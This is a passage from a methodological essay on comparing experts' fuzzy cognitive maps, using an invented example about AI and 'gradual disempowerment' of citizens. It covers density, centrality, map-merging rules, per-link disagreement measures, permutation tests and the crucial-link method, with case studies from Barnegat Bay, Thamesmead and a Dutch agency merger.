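Now suppose that Expert 3 changes the rating for A→V from −3 to +3. Expert 3 would now believe that relying on AI helps citizens press their government. This effect would outweigh the weaker paths through N, so Expert 3 would expect people to gain influence instead of losing it. The map would still have six links and a density of 0.30, and all five centralities would stay the same because −3 and +3 have the same absolute value. A researcher who compared only the shapes of the maps would therefore miss the change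 in the expert's view.

Adding up the weights conceals other differences too. The in-degree of V is 4 in all three maps, but for Experts 1 and 2, 3 comes from N and 1 from A, while for Expert 3, 1 comes from N and 3 from A. The experts therefore appear to agree about V, although their only dispute over the sign of a link involves V.

### Why larger maps are less dense

Density tends to fall as maps grow, for the same reason that the distance ratio does: the number of possible links rises roughly with the square of the number of concepts, and most of them stay empty. If every map had 1.2 links per concept, as Expert 1's does, the densities would be:

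| Concepts | Links | Possible links | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 20 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 12 | 90 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 24 | 380 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 48 | 1,560 | 0.03 |

To keep a density of 0.30 with 40 concepts, someone would have to draw 468 links, or nearly twelve per concept.

Adding detail to a map can also lower its density. Expert 1's colleague explains N→V in two steps, by way of the treasury, so the colleague's map has six concepts and seven links. Its density is 0.23, lower than Expert 2's, although the colleague agrees with Expert 1 about everything. The number of links per concept hardly changes, from 1.20 to 1.17, so it is better for comparing maps of different sizes.

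### What else affects a map's shape

The shape of a map also depends on how the researcher collected it. In the study by Hodgkinson and colleagues, pair rating increased the number of links fivefold. In a map of 12 concepts, that could mean 100 links instead of 20, and a density of 0.76 instead of 0.15. A difference that large would obscure almost any difference between two experts.

Even when everyone follows the same procedure, some people talk for longer. Vasslides and Jensen's interviews lasted from 45 minutes to three hours, and someone who talks for three hours will probably mention more concepts. They may also add causes to concepts that began as transmitters and effects to concepts that began as receivers, so the complexity score depends partly on when they stop drawing.

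Nadkarni and Narayanan (2005), in *Validity of the Structural Properties of Text-Based Causal Maps*, studied causal maps derived from written texts. They concluded that a map's complexity reflects knowledge of the subject rather than a general trait of the person. Centrality was related to cognitive ability. Both measures predicted students' performance, but cognitive ability itself did not. This is decent evidence that a map's shape can carry information about the person who made it. But if complexity reflects knowledge, it should be most useful for telling novices from experts, and less useful for comparing people who all know the subject well.

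In *From Model to Behavior*, however, Moore (2025) found no connection between structural indicators from people's fuzzy cognitive maps and the same people's answers to a behavioural survey. Moore attributes this partly to the difficulty of collecting good maps from individuals, so a connection may exist that the maps were too poor to reveal. Until someone finds one, there's little reason to use the density of an expert's map to predict how that expert would act.

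These studies are harder to compare because they use the same words differently. For Nadkarni and Narayanan, centrality describes how hierarchical a whole map is. Vasslides and Jensen calculate it for each concept, but the abstract of their paper calls the same scores "complexity scores". Yoon and Jetter (2016), in *Comparative Analysis for Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping*, reviewed the measures of content, structure and behaviour that researchers use to compare maps, and applied them to two maps. They found no consensus on which measures to use or how to interpret them, and wrote that the field still needed structural measures suited to maps with directions and weights. Density, for example, counts a link of weight 1 the same as a link of weight 3.

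*Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024) describes an attempt to extract fuzzy cognitive maps from text with large language models. It proposes new measures of how similar two maps are, which correlated positively with human judgements ranked by the Elo system used in chess. Density and the complexity score would benefit from a similar check of whether people who read two maps agree that the one with the higher score shows more complex thinking.

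### Four groups around an estuary

Vasslides and Jensen applied these measures in their own study, interviewing 42 people about Barnegat Bay, a New Jersey estuary with nutrient pollution and many summer visitors. Each person named the important parts of the system, drew arrows between them, and rated each arrow as high, medium or low, which the researchers converted to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The researchers then grouped the 346 different things participants mentioned into 84 categories, putting "housing" and "overdevelopment", for instance, under "development".

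| Average per map | Scientists | Managers | Environmental groups | Local residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 19 | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| Concepts | 20.6 | 21.2 | 29.8 | 19.3 |
| Links | 38.3 | 49 | 64 | 29.5 |
| Links per concept | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Density | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Complexity score | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The groups didn't differ significantly in density (p = 0.129) or complexity (p = 0.492), but the environmental groups' maps had significantly more concepts (p = 0.02). Vasslides and Jensen take the similar averages as a sign that all the groups recognize how complex the estuary is. That may be true, but two of the groups had only six members, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. The residents' average complexity score was nearly twice the managers', and even that difference wasn't significant.

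The densities also show the effect of map size. Environmental groups and residents both averaged 0.08, although the environmental groups drew 2.1 links per concept and the residents only 1.5. The densities matched because the environmental groups' maps were half again as large.

Centrality was more informative. Development was the most central category for managers (3.93) and residents (3.0), and the second most central for environmental groups (3.50) and scientists (1.91). Only eight categories appeared in the groups' top fours, and six of them were shared by at least half of the groups. The groups also differed in the direction of their links. Scientists saw seagrass mainly as affected by other things, with an in-degree twice its out-degree, while for residents its out-degree was moderately larger.

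Managers, environmental groups and residents all regarded development as highly important. Vasslides and Jensen then held development at its lowest level and calculated what each group's combined map implied. The bay's economic value rose in the managers' map and fell in the maps of the environmental groups and the residents. They suggest that the results differed because the groups pay attention to different things. Managers regulate fish, crabs and birds, and in their map less development meant more wildlife and therefore more income from harvesting and recreation. The environmental groups included taxes and land prices, which development raises. This is probably the most important disagreement in the study for anyone deciding whether to limit building around the bay, and comparing the centrality of development in the maps would not have revealed it.

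Comparing all the centralities at once didn't show whether groups agreed about the direction of an effect either. Vasslides and Jensen plotted the 42 people so that those with similar centralities appeared close together. The environmental groups and the residents hardly overlapped, yet their combined maps agreed about the direction of the economic effect. The plot also only roughly represents the individual maps. Its stress, a measure of how badly two dimensions distort the original differences, was 0.279, and a common rule of thumb is to distrust anything above 0.2.

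### Two groups in one London district

Pluchinotta, Salvia and Zimmermann (2022), in *The importance of eliciting stakeholders' system boundary perceptions for problem structuring*, obtained a similar result with much larger maps. They worked in Thamesmead, a district of south-east London where a housing association is planning 30 years of regeneration. Two four-person groups each built a map of what would sustain the quality of the area's buildings, green spaces and water. One group came from local government, a water company, an environmental organisation and the Environment Agency, and the other from the housing association.

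The maps had 246 and 220 links and roughly 100 concepts each, so both densities were only about 0.02. Although the maps were very similar in shape, their contents differed a great deal. The housing association's map had 23 concepts to do with governance, while the other group's had just one, "funding".

Pluchinotta and colleagues calculated centrality by counting arrows, without weights. The most central concept was recreational use of the natural environment for the first group and the investment programme for the housing association. This difference fits what the two groups do and is useful to know before a meeting. Biodiversity came second in both maps, but the groups had different beliefs about it. The first group thought that more visitors would reduce biodiversity, which would make the place less attractive to visitors. The housing association's map didn't include this loop, and the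 association wrote instead about action plans and indicators for biodiversity.

A low centrality score can also mislead. At the final workshop, participants agreed to focus on how residents use the green spaces and water. This concept had only medium centrality in the housing association's map, so discussing only the few most central concepts might have left it out.

Betweenness, another kind of centrality, counts how often a concept lies on the shortest path between two others. Pluchinotta and colleagues considered it but chose the simpler count because they wanted only each concept's immediate links. Betweenness would do worse in the three-expert example, although it sounds better suited to finding the concepts an argument runs through. Its basic form ignores weights, so it gives the same results for Experts 1 and 3 (1.5 for N, 1 for V and 0.5 for A) and would rank A below N for Expert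 3, whose main worry is A.

### Merged maps and disputed concepts

Centrality becomes more misleading when researchers average a group's maps first, as Vasslides and Jensen did. Ratings with opposite signs then partly cancel out, so a concept can look unimportant to a group because the group disagrees about it. For the three invented experts, the average centrality of A is 3.3, but in their merged map it is only 2.0, because their ratings of A→V (+1, +1 and −3) average −0.33.

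The gap between these two figures points to the link with opposite signs, since it appears only for A and V, the two ends of that link. The same check on Barnegat Bay gives a small gap for development. The four groups' scores, weighted by the number of people, average 2.82, while the score in the map of all 42 people is 2.75. At least one link to or from development must therefore have had opposite signs in different groups' maps. The figures don't show which link, but anyone with the maps can look up the signs directly.

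Without opposite signs, centralities can occasionally locate a dispute. The centralities for Experts 1 and 2 differ by 3 points on both S and N and match on every other concept, so the disputed link is presumably S→N. This works only because the two maps differ on a single link. Between Experts 1 and 3, the largest differences are 4 points on N and 4 on A, which would suggest a dispute about how N and A affect each other, but neither expert's map has a link between those two concepts.

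Centrality is more useful at an earlier stage, when experts have drawn their maps of gradual disempowerment freely and the researcher needs to decide which concepts to ask everyone about. If Expert 3 had drawn freely and A ranked near the top, AI advice would belong on the fixed list even if nobody else had mentioned it. A concept that is central for several experts belongs on the list too, but its rank doesn't show whether they agree about its causes or effects. To find that out, the researcher has to compare their ratings of each link.

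## Finding the links and signs on which experts disagree

To find out where experts disagree, a researcher has to compare their maps one link at a time. The differences come in several kinds, and each calls for a different follow-up question:

| Kind of dispute | Example | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| One expert draws a link and another doesn't | S→N: Expert 2 gives 0, the others −3 and −2 | Why would there be no effect? |
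| Opposite signs | A→V: Experts 1 and 2 give +1, Expert 3 gives −3 | What does each expert imagine happening? |
| Different strengths | N→V: +3, +3 and +1 | What would a strong effect look like? |
| A direct link against a chain | Expert 1 draws N→V, and the colleague goes through the treasury | Is there any other route from N to V? |
| A concept that only one expert uses | A fourth expert adds "governments can watch their citizens" | Did the others reject it or overlook it? |

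The last two kinds may not be disagreements. *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (2020) notes that two experts' models can differ because the experts focus on different areas, or because one has a more detailed picture of the same area. It advises finding the reason before combining the models. For example, an economist and a political scientist could draw maps that share almost no links and still accept every link in each other's map.

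Also asking experts which of two concepts is upstream of the other can help to separate a difference in detail from a difference in belief. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) compares this question with asking about individual links. Expert 1 and the colleague would disagree about a direct link from N to V, but both would put N upstream of V. The question doesn't work inside a feedback loop, because each concept is upstream of the other.

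Some experts draw both the direct link and the chain, as all three do with N→H and N→V→H. They may believe that being needed helps people steer society in some way that doesn't involve the government, for instance because companies have to compete for workers. Or they may have counted one effect twice. In experiments by Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026, *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*), people learning a chain from X to Y to Z often came to believe that X also affected Z directly, although it didn't. To find out which explanation is right, a researcher can ask the experts whether N would still affect H if V stayed the same.

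### What an undrawn link means

An expert might leave a link out of a freely drawn map for at least four reasons: they think there is no effect, they never considered it, they don't know whether there is one, or they find it too obvious to draw. Only the first is a disagreement with someone who drew the link.

For *Consensus in Software Engineering*, Johnson, Ralph and colleagues (2018) asked 60 researchers at a conference to choose about 10 of 28 cards naming possible influences on the success of software engineering, then connect them with arrows rated from −3 to +3. Only one link, from team quality to success, appeared in at least half of the maps. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the field has little consensus. They may be right, but the procedure also limited how often a link could appear, because participants who left out a card could not draw its links, even if they believed in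 them. Only 52 per cent of participants chose the card "developer motivation", so at most 52 per cent could have linked it to success. Twenty per cent did, or about 38 per cent of those who had chosen the card.

Johnson and colleagues allowed for this when they merged the maps. They assumed an effect close to zero if a participant had chosen two concepts but drawn no link between them. If the participant had chosen neither concept, they assigned the link the full range from −3.5 to +3.5, and gave such wide ranges less influence on the result. They also warned that counting direct links can understate a concept's importance. A quarter of participants linked developer skill directly to success, but 38 per cent linked it to team quality, which was the most commonly chosen cause of success.

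Reading a gap between two chosen concepts as "almost no effect" still assumes that people mean this when they leave one. In the formal theory of causal diagrams, as Ambuehl and colleagues explain, an arrow means only that an effect is possible, while a missing arrow rules it out. Nobody knows whether people who draw diagrams see it that way. In an experiment by Ambuehl and Huang, participants spent 100 rounds with three variables, then answered questions about the effects and also drew them. Their answers predicted their choices well, but their drawings predicted neither their choices nor their answers. If this happens with three variables, we should be at least as cautious about a freehand map of AI's effects on society.

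A list has the drawback that it can suggest links that an expert would otherwise have ignored, which is another reason to begin with a free interview, as Nadkarni and Nah do. For each link that the expert didn't mention in the interview, the questionnaire could then offer these answers:

| Answer | What to record |
|---|---|
| There is no effect | 0 |
| There is an effect, but only through other concepts | 0 for the direct link, and the chain |
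| There is an effect, which I hadn't considered before | The rating, with a note |
| There is an effect, which I took for granted | The rating, with a note |
| It could go either way | The circumstances, with a rating for each |
| I don't know | A blank |

Klintwall, Bellander and Cervin (2021), in *Perceived Causal Problem Networks*, used a questionnaire with some of these distinctions. Their respondents, who had symptoms of depression, chose up to three of their other problems as causes of each problem, or "none". They then divided 100 per cent between the chosen causes and an option called "other causes / don't know". This format separates "none" from uncertainty, but combines uncertainty with belief in a cause that isn't on the list. The limit of three is also a problem, because a cause that a respondent didn't choose may have been their fourth choice.

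Whether a link counts as disputed can depend on whether an expert rates it zero or leaves it blank. If Expert 2 had answered "I don't know" for S→N instead of 0, the remaining ratings would be −3 and −2, which is hardly a disagreement.

Experts may also be only partly sure that a link exists. *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2025) asks them for the probability that each link exists, and treats 0 and 1 as certain answers and anything in between as a softer opinion. A researcher could combine this with a rating of strength. Expert 2 might then say that S→N has a 20 per cent chance of existing but would have a strength of −3 if it did, which differs from being sure that AI will never make people less needed. Asking for two numbers per link doubles the work, though. The same paper limits the number of questions by selecting those whose answers would be most informative.

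### Measures for each link

Once all the experts have rated the same links, a researcher can sort the links by how much the ratings differ. Suppose n experts give a link the ratings x₁ to xₙ, with a mean of x̄. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

variance = [(x₁ − x̄)² + … + (xₙ − x̄)²] / n

A second measure is the share of expert pairs who give the link opposite signs. If p experts give it a plus and m give it a minus, this is:

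opposite-sign share = (p × m) / [n(n − 1) / 2]

| Link | Ratings | Mean | Variance | Opposite-sign share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→V | +1, +1, −3 | −0.33 | 3.56 | 0.67 |
| S→N | −3, 0, −2 | −1.67 | 1.56 | 0 |
| S→A | +1, +1, +3 | +1.67 | 0.89 | 0 |
| N→V | +3, +3, +1 | +2.33 | 0.89 | 0 |
| V→H | +2, +2, +3 | +2.33 | 0.22 | 0 |
| N→H | +2, +2, +1 | +1.67 | 0.22 | 0 |

A→V has by far the largest variance and is the only link whose sign the experts dispute. How much this disagreement affects their conclusions depends on the rest of their maps. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n, as statisticians do when the experts are a sample from a larger group, would raise every variance in the table by half and leave the order unchanged.

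Neither measure is enough by itself. The ratings for N→V have a variance of 0.89, the same as ratings of +1, +1 and −1, even though the three experts who rated N→V agree about its direction. The opposite-sign share distinguishes these cases, but it counts a +1 against a −1 the same as a +3 against a −3. Its maximum also depends on the number of experts. It is 1 for two experts, 0.67 for three, and close to 0.5 for a large group, so shares from groups of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

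The variance also mixes disagreement about whether a link exists with disagreement about its strength, because it counts an undrawn link as a weight of zero. Aminpour and colleagues separated the two by recording how many people in a group drew a link, then calculating the mean and standard deviation of the weights for only those people. For S→N, two of the three experts drew the link, and their weights have a mean of −2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The disagreement is therefore almost entirely about whether the effect exists.

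Some evidence suggests that modest differences in a link's strength matter less than differences in its sign. Osoba and Kosko expected analysts reading the same text to agree more about the signs of links than about their weights. They took their own map of the "Thucydides trap", the theory that a rising power and an established one tend to go to war, and replaced every weight with +1 or −1. The simplified map made similar predictions. They tested only one map, so researchers would need to repeat the check on others.

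Experts can also agree by chance, especially if nearly every link on the list is an obvious plus. Several coefficients correct for this. *CKH* (2022) suggests two of them for ratings of causal links, Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa, and its authors knew of no earlier use in building causal graphs. A third, Krippendorff's alpha, is:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the share of expert pairs who disagree, averaged over the links. Dₑ is the share of pairs that would disagree if drawn at random from all the ratings. An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

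The three experts' ratings form 18 pairs, three for each of the six links. If the researcher compares only the signs of the ratings (plus, minus or zero), 4 pairs disagree, two on S→N and two on A→V, so the observed disagreement Dₒ is 0.22. The 18 pooled ratings include 14 pluses, 3 minuses and a zero, so the disagreement expected by chance, Dₑ, is 0.39 and α is 0.42.

That figure depends heavily on which links the researcher includes, even when the experts' beliefs stay the same. If the researcher drops S→N from the list, the experts agree on 13 of the remaining 15 pairs, but α falls to 0, because almost every sign left is a plus and signs paired at random would agree just as often. If the researcher instead adds the 14 links that nobody rated and counts them as unanimous zeros, α rises to 0.85. Alpha also describes the whole list, so it can't show which link is in dispute. It is better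 suited to checking whether two people code the same interviews in the same way.

### What averaging hides

Opposite signs cancel out in an average, so a link that one expert rates +3 and another rates −3 disappears from the group map. A→V could disappear too, since its average is already the weakest of the six. If a fourth expert rated it +1, its average would be exactly 0, and the group map would lack a link that all four experts had drawn.

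*How to Combine Models?* (Schuerkamp, Giabbanelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the default method for merging fuzzy cognitive maps. It includes every link that appears in at least one map, and averages the link's weight over only the maps that contain it. S→N would get −2.5 instead of −1.67, because Expert 2's map lacks the link and is left out of the average. The default method can therefore hide a dispute about whether a link exists as well as a dispute about its sign.

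Merging maps also spreads individual errors. In one example, a participant wrongly believes that exercise makes people eat so much more that the extra food outweighs the benefits. The merged map preserves this belief, so a simulation based on the map can give wrong results. With the default method, a link that only one expert in a hundred draws keeps the full weight that expert gave it.

Schuerkamp and colleagues looked at eight published alternatives. Researchers had tried six of them on real cases but had compared only two with the default, and nobody had stated what a good method should achieve. They therefore proposed nine criteria, partly from social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual opinions into a collective one. They used the criteria to compare three rules for deciding which links to include:

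| Rule | A link stays if it is in | Links kept from the three experts | If every map has a loop, will the merged map have one? | If no map has a loop, will the merged map have none? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | at least one map | 6 | Yes | Not always |
| Majority | more than half of the maps | 6 | Not always | Not always |
| Intersection | every map | 5 (without S→N) | Not always | Yes |

All three rules keep any link that everyone drew, add none that nobody drew, and treat the participants equally. The last column shows that merging can produce a belief nobody holds. If one person thinks eating affects exercise and another thinks exercise affects eating, the union contains a loop that neither drew.

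The right rule depends on what the maps are for. Schuerkamp and colleagues distinguish physical systems, where measurements can show who is wrong, from social ones, where a map partly expresses its author's values. Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit either type well, because it is a claim about what will happen that nobody can check yet. A majority rule would remove a mistake made by one expert, but it would also remove a mechanism that only one expert had noticed.

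None of the three rules reveals the dispute over the sign of A→V, because they depend only on whether experts drew a link. All three experts drew this one, so even the intersection rule keeps it. A simple fix is to treat "A→V with a plus" and "A→V with a minus" as two different links. The majority rule then keeps the plus, and the intersection rule keeps neither. Anyone who needs a merged map could also print the variance and the opposite-sign share next to each weight.

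### Disputes that come from the wording

Two people can agree about the world and still give a link opposite signs. Olazabal, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Reproducibility in Participatory Systems Modelling*, warn that interviewees understand the conventions of fuzzy cognitive maps differently, and that analysts add their own biases. For example, an expert might give N→V a minus sign only because losing leverage is bad for citizens. Or an expert might call the concept "states and firms can do without people", and the researcher might file it under N and forget to reverse the signs of its links.

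Reading each link back as a sentence would catch both mistakes. For N→V, the researcher could ask, "If states and firms needed people less, would citizens find it easier or harder to press their government?"

False agreements are harder to catch, because a researcher looking for disputes has no reason to examine links that experts rate the same. Two experts might both rate A→V as −3, one thinking of AI companies that slant the news and the other of citizens who stop following politics because an AI system does it for them. They would want different remedies, but comparing their ratings would not reveal this difference.

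Some sign disputes also turn out to be about the relative strength or timing of effects. AI advice could inform citizens and manipulate them at the same time, so each expert's rating of A→V may be a net figure. The researcher could split A into "people use AI to understand politics" and "AI providers influence what people hear". Experts 1 and 3 might then agree on the signs of both new links and differ only about which effect is stronger. Expert 1 might also be thinking of the next five years and Expert 3 of the next fifty. Their remaining disagreement would be narrower and probably easier to study.

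If the maps come from texts or interviews, the people who code them add disagreements of their own. Ambuehl and colleagues report on a study by Andre and coauthors, who asked people to write down what had caused inflation to rise and had two assistants turn each answer into a diagram. When one assistant drew a link, the other drew it too 77 per cent of the time. The two diagrams were identical for 51 per cent of the answers, but if one assistant's diagram included an indirect effect, the chance that the other's was identical fell to 21 per cent. This is discouraging for work on gradual disempowerment, where most of the proposed mechanisms are indirect. *iTAG* (2026) reports apparently better agreement, with an α of 0.79 for 11 people who marked causal links in texts. But the calculation covers every ordered pair of concepts, including any that nobody linked, and such pairs can raise α a great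 deal.

Automatic comparison also has difficulties with wording. In *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence*, human raters ranked maps extracted from 20 short passages by repeatedly choosing the better of two. The study then used the top-ranked map for each passage as the standard and tested whether ranking the other maps by their similarity to it matched the raters' order.

| How the measure matches links | Mean correlation with human rankings |
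|---|---|
| Exact wording | 0.016 |
| Similar wording (best of four measures) | 0.152 |
| Similar wording, with partial credit for a wrong sign (best of four) | 0.415 |

Exact matching was practically useless. Allowing for different wording helped a little and giving partial credit helped much more, but even the best result has a wide 95 per cent confidence interval (0.22 to 0.61). The study is now mostly of historical interest because it used small language models from 2023 and 2024. It also measured how well a map represents a passage rather than how far two experts disagree.

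The partial credit would be harmful in a comparison of experts. Let T be the number of links that match in wording and sign, P the number that match only in wording, F the number of extra links and M the number of missing ones. The score is:

(2T + P) / (2T + P + F + M)

Experts 1 and 3 have five links with the same sign and one with opposite signs, and neither has a link that the other lacks. Their score is 11/11, or 1, the same as for identical maps. It would still be 1 if they disagreed about the sign of every link. People judging an extraction may reasonably think that a link with the wrong sign is better than no link, but someone looking for disputes needs to find the links with opposite signs.

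### Telling a disagreement from noise

Repeated ratings are as useful for single links as for distance ratios, because a difference between two experts is weak evidence of disagreement unless it is larger than the difference between one expert's own ratings on two occasions. Suppose the three experts rate all the links again two weeks later, and their ratings typically change by one point. The average difference between two experts is clearly larger than that on A→V (2.67 points) and S→N (2 points). On V→H and N→H it is only 0.67 points, which could easily be noise.

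Most of the published figures on repeated ratings come from psychotherapy research, in which people rate how far their own problems cause one another. Klintwall and colleagues had their respondents rate the links twice in the same session. Two later studies used interviews about a week apart: Kaariniemi, Bosund and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived causal networks created using structured interviews*, and Reichert, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived causal networks in patients with fibromyalgia and depression*. The table gives the average correlation between people's first and second answers:

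| Study | People | Links | Centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klintwall and colleagues | 231 adults with symptoms of depression | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Kaariniemi and colleagues | 21 adolescents | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Reichert and colleagues | 100 patients | 0.62 | 0.76 |

In all three studies, the ratings of links were less stable than centrality. Klintwall and colleagues think this is because people tended to pick the same problem as a strong cause both times, but changed their minds about what it caused. This instability is inconvenient because locating a dispute requires the ratings of links rather than centrality.

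Reichert and colleagues attribute half of the inconsistencies to real changes in the patients' symptoms and 26 per cent to the method. An expert's opinion about AI and politics should change less in a week than a patient's sleep does, but the expert is also rating effects nobody has fully observed yet. The correlations also don't show how often people reversed a sign, and Klintwall and colleagues collected only positive links. A study of AI experts would need its own repeat ratings, at least for the links that seem disputed.

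Freely drawn maps vary in their concepts too. In *Cognitive-affective maps (CAMs) as measurement tool*, Gros, Reuter and colleagues (2024) had 62 people draw maps about universal basic income twice, between 7 and 24 days apart. On average, only 52 per cent of the concepts were the same or similar in meaning both times. These maps record thoughts and feelings rather than specifically causes, so the figure for causal maps may differ. But if it is near 52 per cent, the fact that one expert uses a concept and another doesn't is very weak evidence that they disagree.

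With more experts, a researcher can test whether those who expect gradual disempowerment rate a link differently from those who don't. The usual method is to calculate the difference between the two camps' average ratings, then randomly shuffle the experts between the camps thousands of times and recalculate the difference after each shuffle. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the camps probably differ on that link.

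Testing many links makes false alarms likely. With 20 links and a 5 per cent error rate, a researcher should expect about one false alarm even if the camps don't differ, and the chance of at least one is 64 per cent if the tests are independent. Testing all 132 possible links of a twelve-concept map would produce six or seven on average.

*Gendered networks of psychological adaptation under prolonged war* uses this kind of test to compare men and women on 45 links, with 5,000 shuffles. These links are statistical associations between questionnaire answers, not links that anyone drew, but the test works the same way. The largest difference had a p-value of 0.043, meaning that 4.3 per cent of the shuffles produced a difference at least as large. It would have counted as significant if the researchers had tested only that link. After they corrected for the number of tests, no difference was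 significant.

Corrections like this are hard to satisfy with few experts. Ten experts can form two camps of five in 252 ways. Even if everyone in one camp rated a link higher than everyone in the other, the p-value could not fall below 2/252, or 0.008. The strictest correction for 20 links requires 0.0025. Two camps of six could just meet that threshold, with a p-value of 2/924, or 0.002. A researcher with ten experts would do better to choose two or three links before seeing any ratings and test only those. Three experts are too few for such a test, because there are only three ways to separate one of them from the other two.

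Comparing camps can also miss disputes within a camp. Experts 1 and 3 would be in the same camp because both expect people to lose influence, so the test would average their +1 and −3 for A→V. The variance and the opposite-sign share are therefore worth calculating within each camp too.

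## Which disputed links change the conclusion

Settling the most disputed link, A→V, might not bring the three invented experts' views on human influence any closer, because experts can differ sharply about a link that barely affects their conclusions. A group also rarely has time to discuss every disputed link. Lavin and Giabbanelli (2017) mention a map of obesity in which experts' ratings varied significantly on a third of the links.

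Septer, Dijkstra and Stokman (2012), in *Detecting and measuring crucial differences between cognitive maps*, proposed a way to find the crucial link, the one on which agreement would bring people's conclusions closest together. They calculate each person's conclusion from that person's map, then work out, for each link, how much closer the conclusions would be if everyone agreed on it. The crucial link resembles what forecasters call a crux, but it is calculated from the maps, so nobody has to name it.

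### From a map to a conclusion

The calculation starts with single paths. If a path has k links with weights w₁ to wₖ, and b is the largest weight allowed, its strength is:

path strength = (w₁ × w₂ × … × wₖ) / b^(k − 1)

For Expert 1, the path S→N→V→H has a strength of (−3 × 3 × 2) / 3², or −2.

The division keeps the strength of every path between −3 and +3, however many steps it has, because Septer and colleagues think a long argument can be as strong as a short one. In practice, longer paths still tend to be weaker. One moderate link has a strength of 2, a chain of two moderate links has 1.33, and a chain of five has 0.40. Expert 1's colleague goes from N to V through the treasury and rates both steps +3, which makes the chain as strong as Expert 1's direct link. If the colleague had rated both steps +2, the chain would have been less than half as strong.

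The total effect of one concept on another is the average strength of all the indirect paths that the list of links allows. A path that an expert rejects has a strength of 0 and still counts in the average. These are the results for the effect of S on H:

| Path | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S→N→H | −2.00 | 0 | −0.67 |
| S→N→V→H | −2.00 | 0 | −0.67 |
| S→A→V→H | +0.22 | +0.22 | −3.00 |
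| Total effect | −1.26 | +0.07 | −1.44 |

A negative total means that people steer society less as AI does more of society's work. Experts 1 and 3 expect this, while Expert 2 expects almost no change. Experts 1 and 2 have the most similar maps by the distance ratio, but their conclusions differ by 1.33. That is nearly as much as the largest difference, which is 1.52, between the conclusions of Experts 2 and 3. The conclusions of Experts 1 and 3 differ by only 0.19, although one worries about people no longer being needed and the other mainly about AI advice.

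Some maps have several outcomes that people care about, which Septer and colleagues call goals. They combine the total effects on the goals into a weighted average, the total result:

total result = (s₁ × TE₁ + s₂ × TE₂ + …) / (s₁ + s₂ + …)

TE₁ is the total effect on the first goal, and s₁ is how much the person cares about that goal. The invented example has only one goal, H, so each expert's total result is the total effect in the table.

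To find the crucial link, a researcher replaces everyone's rating of one link with the group's average, leaves the other ratings unchanged, recalculates the conclusions and calculates their variance. The researcher then restores the original ratings and repeats this for the next link.

| Link on which all agree | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Variance of conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.26 | +0.07 | −1.44 | 0.458 |
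| S→N | −0.67 | −0.67 | −1.37 | 0.110 |
| A→V | −1.36 | −0.02 | −0.56 | 0.300 |
| S→A | −1.21 | +0.12 | −1.00 | 0.343 |
| V→H | −1.36 | +0.09 | −1.17 | 0.412 |
| N→H | −1.15 | +0.07 | −1.59 | 0.497 |
| N→V | −1.11 | +0.07 | −1.74 | 0.566 |

The dispute over S→N affects the conclusion most. Agreement on this link would remove 76 per cent of the variance, because it is the only link that separates Expert 2 from Expert 1. Agreement on A→V, the most disputed link, would remove only 34 per cent. It would make Expert 3 much less pessimistic but leave Experts 1 and 2 as far apart as before, since neither thinks AI advice matters much.

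Agreeing on a link can also move experts' conclusions further apart. This would happen with N→V, which a facilitator might choose because it looks easy to settle. Expert 3 rates this link as weak, so adopting the average of 2.33 would give that expert a further reason for pessimism. Expert 1 would become slightly less pessimistic. Expert 2's conclusion wouldn't change, because AI has no effect on N in Expert 2's map.

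The same search works for pairs of links. The best pair here is S→N and A→V, which would leave a variance of only 0.018. The number of combinations rises quickly as the list gets longer, but a computer can check every pair in a map of this kind almost instantly.

### A merger of two inspection agencies

Septer and colleagues tried the method on a real dispute over a merger. In January 2006, two Dutch agencies that inspected food and commodities became one. They had often visited the same companies, and management hoped that combined visits would raise productivity. Some employees supported the merger and others opposed it.

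The researchers interviewed 10 employees about the consequences of the merger, and six of them drew maps. Seven consequences came up in at least half of the interviews: new IT systems, new tasks, responsibility, job satisfaction, collaboration, productivity and the quality of output. No other concept came up in more than two. The researchers also checked whether different wordings meant the same thing, and found that "less responsibility" and "more control" did. Their final list had 22 links between the merger and these seven consequences, including links from one consequence to another. They treated job satisfaction, collaboration, productivity and the quality of output as the goals.

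In 2007 they invited 247 employees to rate the links in an online questionnaire. 151 completed it, but the results cover only 94 of them. The paper doesn't explain the drop, but it treats "I don't know" as a missing answer, so the researchers probably excluded people whose maps had gaps. If so, the analysis leaves out many of the people who were unsure, who might be the easiest to influence through discussion.

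The total result had a correlation of 0.57 with employees' attitude to the merger, which the researchers measured with three questions. This accounts for about a third of the variation in attitude, which is respectable for a calculation that uses only a person's ratings of links. Some of the remaining variation is likely to be noise, because answers to the three attitude questions agreed only moderately with one another (Cronbach's alpha was 0.64). One question was also about whether the employee had personally benefited, and someone could answer yes while thinking the merger was bad for the agency.

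The correlation is weaker evidence that the ratings caused the attitudes. Employees answered a year after the merger, and those who disliked it may have rated all its effects harshly for that reason. If so, persuading them about one link would change their map but not their attitude.

Before any agreement, the variance of the total results was 0.277. This is how it would change with agreement on some of the links:

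| Link | Variance of ratings | Rank | Variance of results after agreement | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger→responsibility | 2.575 | 1 | 0.117 | 1 |
| New tasks→job satisfaction | 2.192 | 2 | 0.205 | 3 |
| Merger→job satisfaction | 2.133 | 3 | 0.255 | 11 |
| New tasks→collaboration | 1.180 | 7 | 0.190 | 2 |
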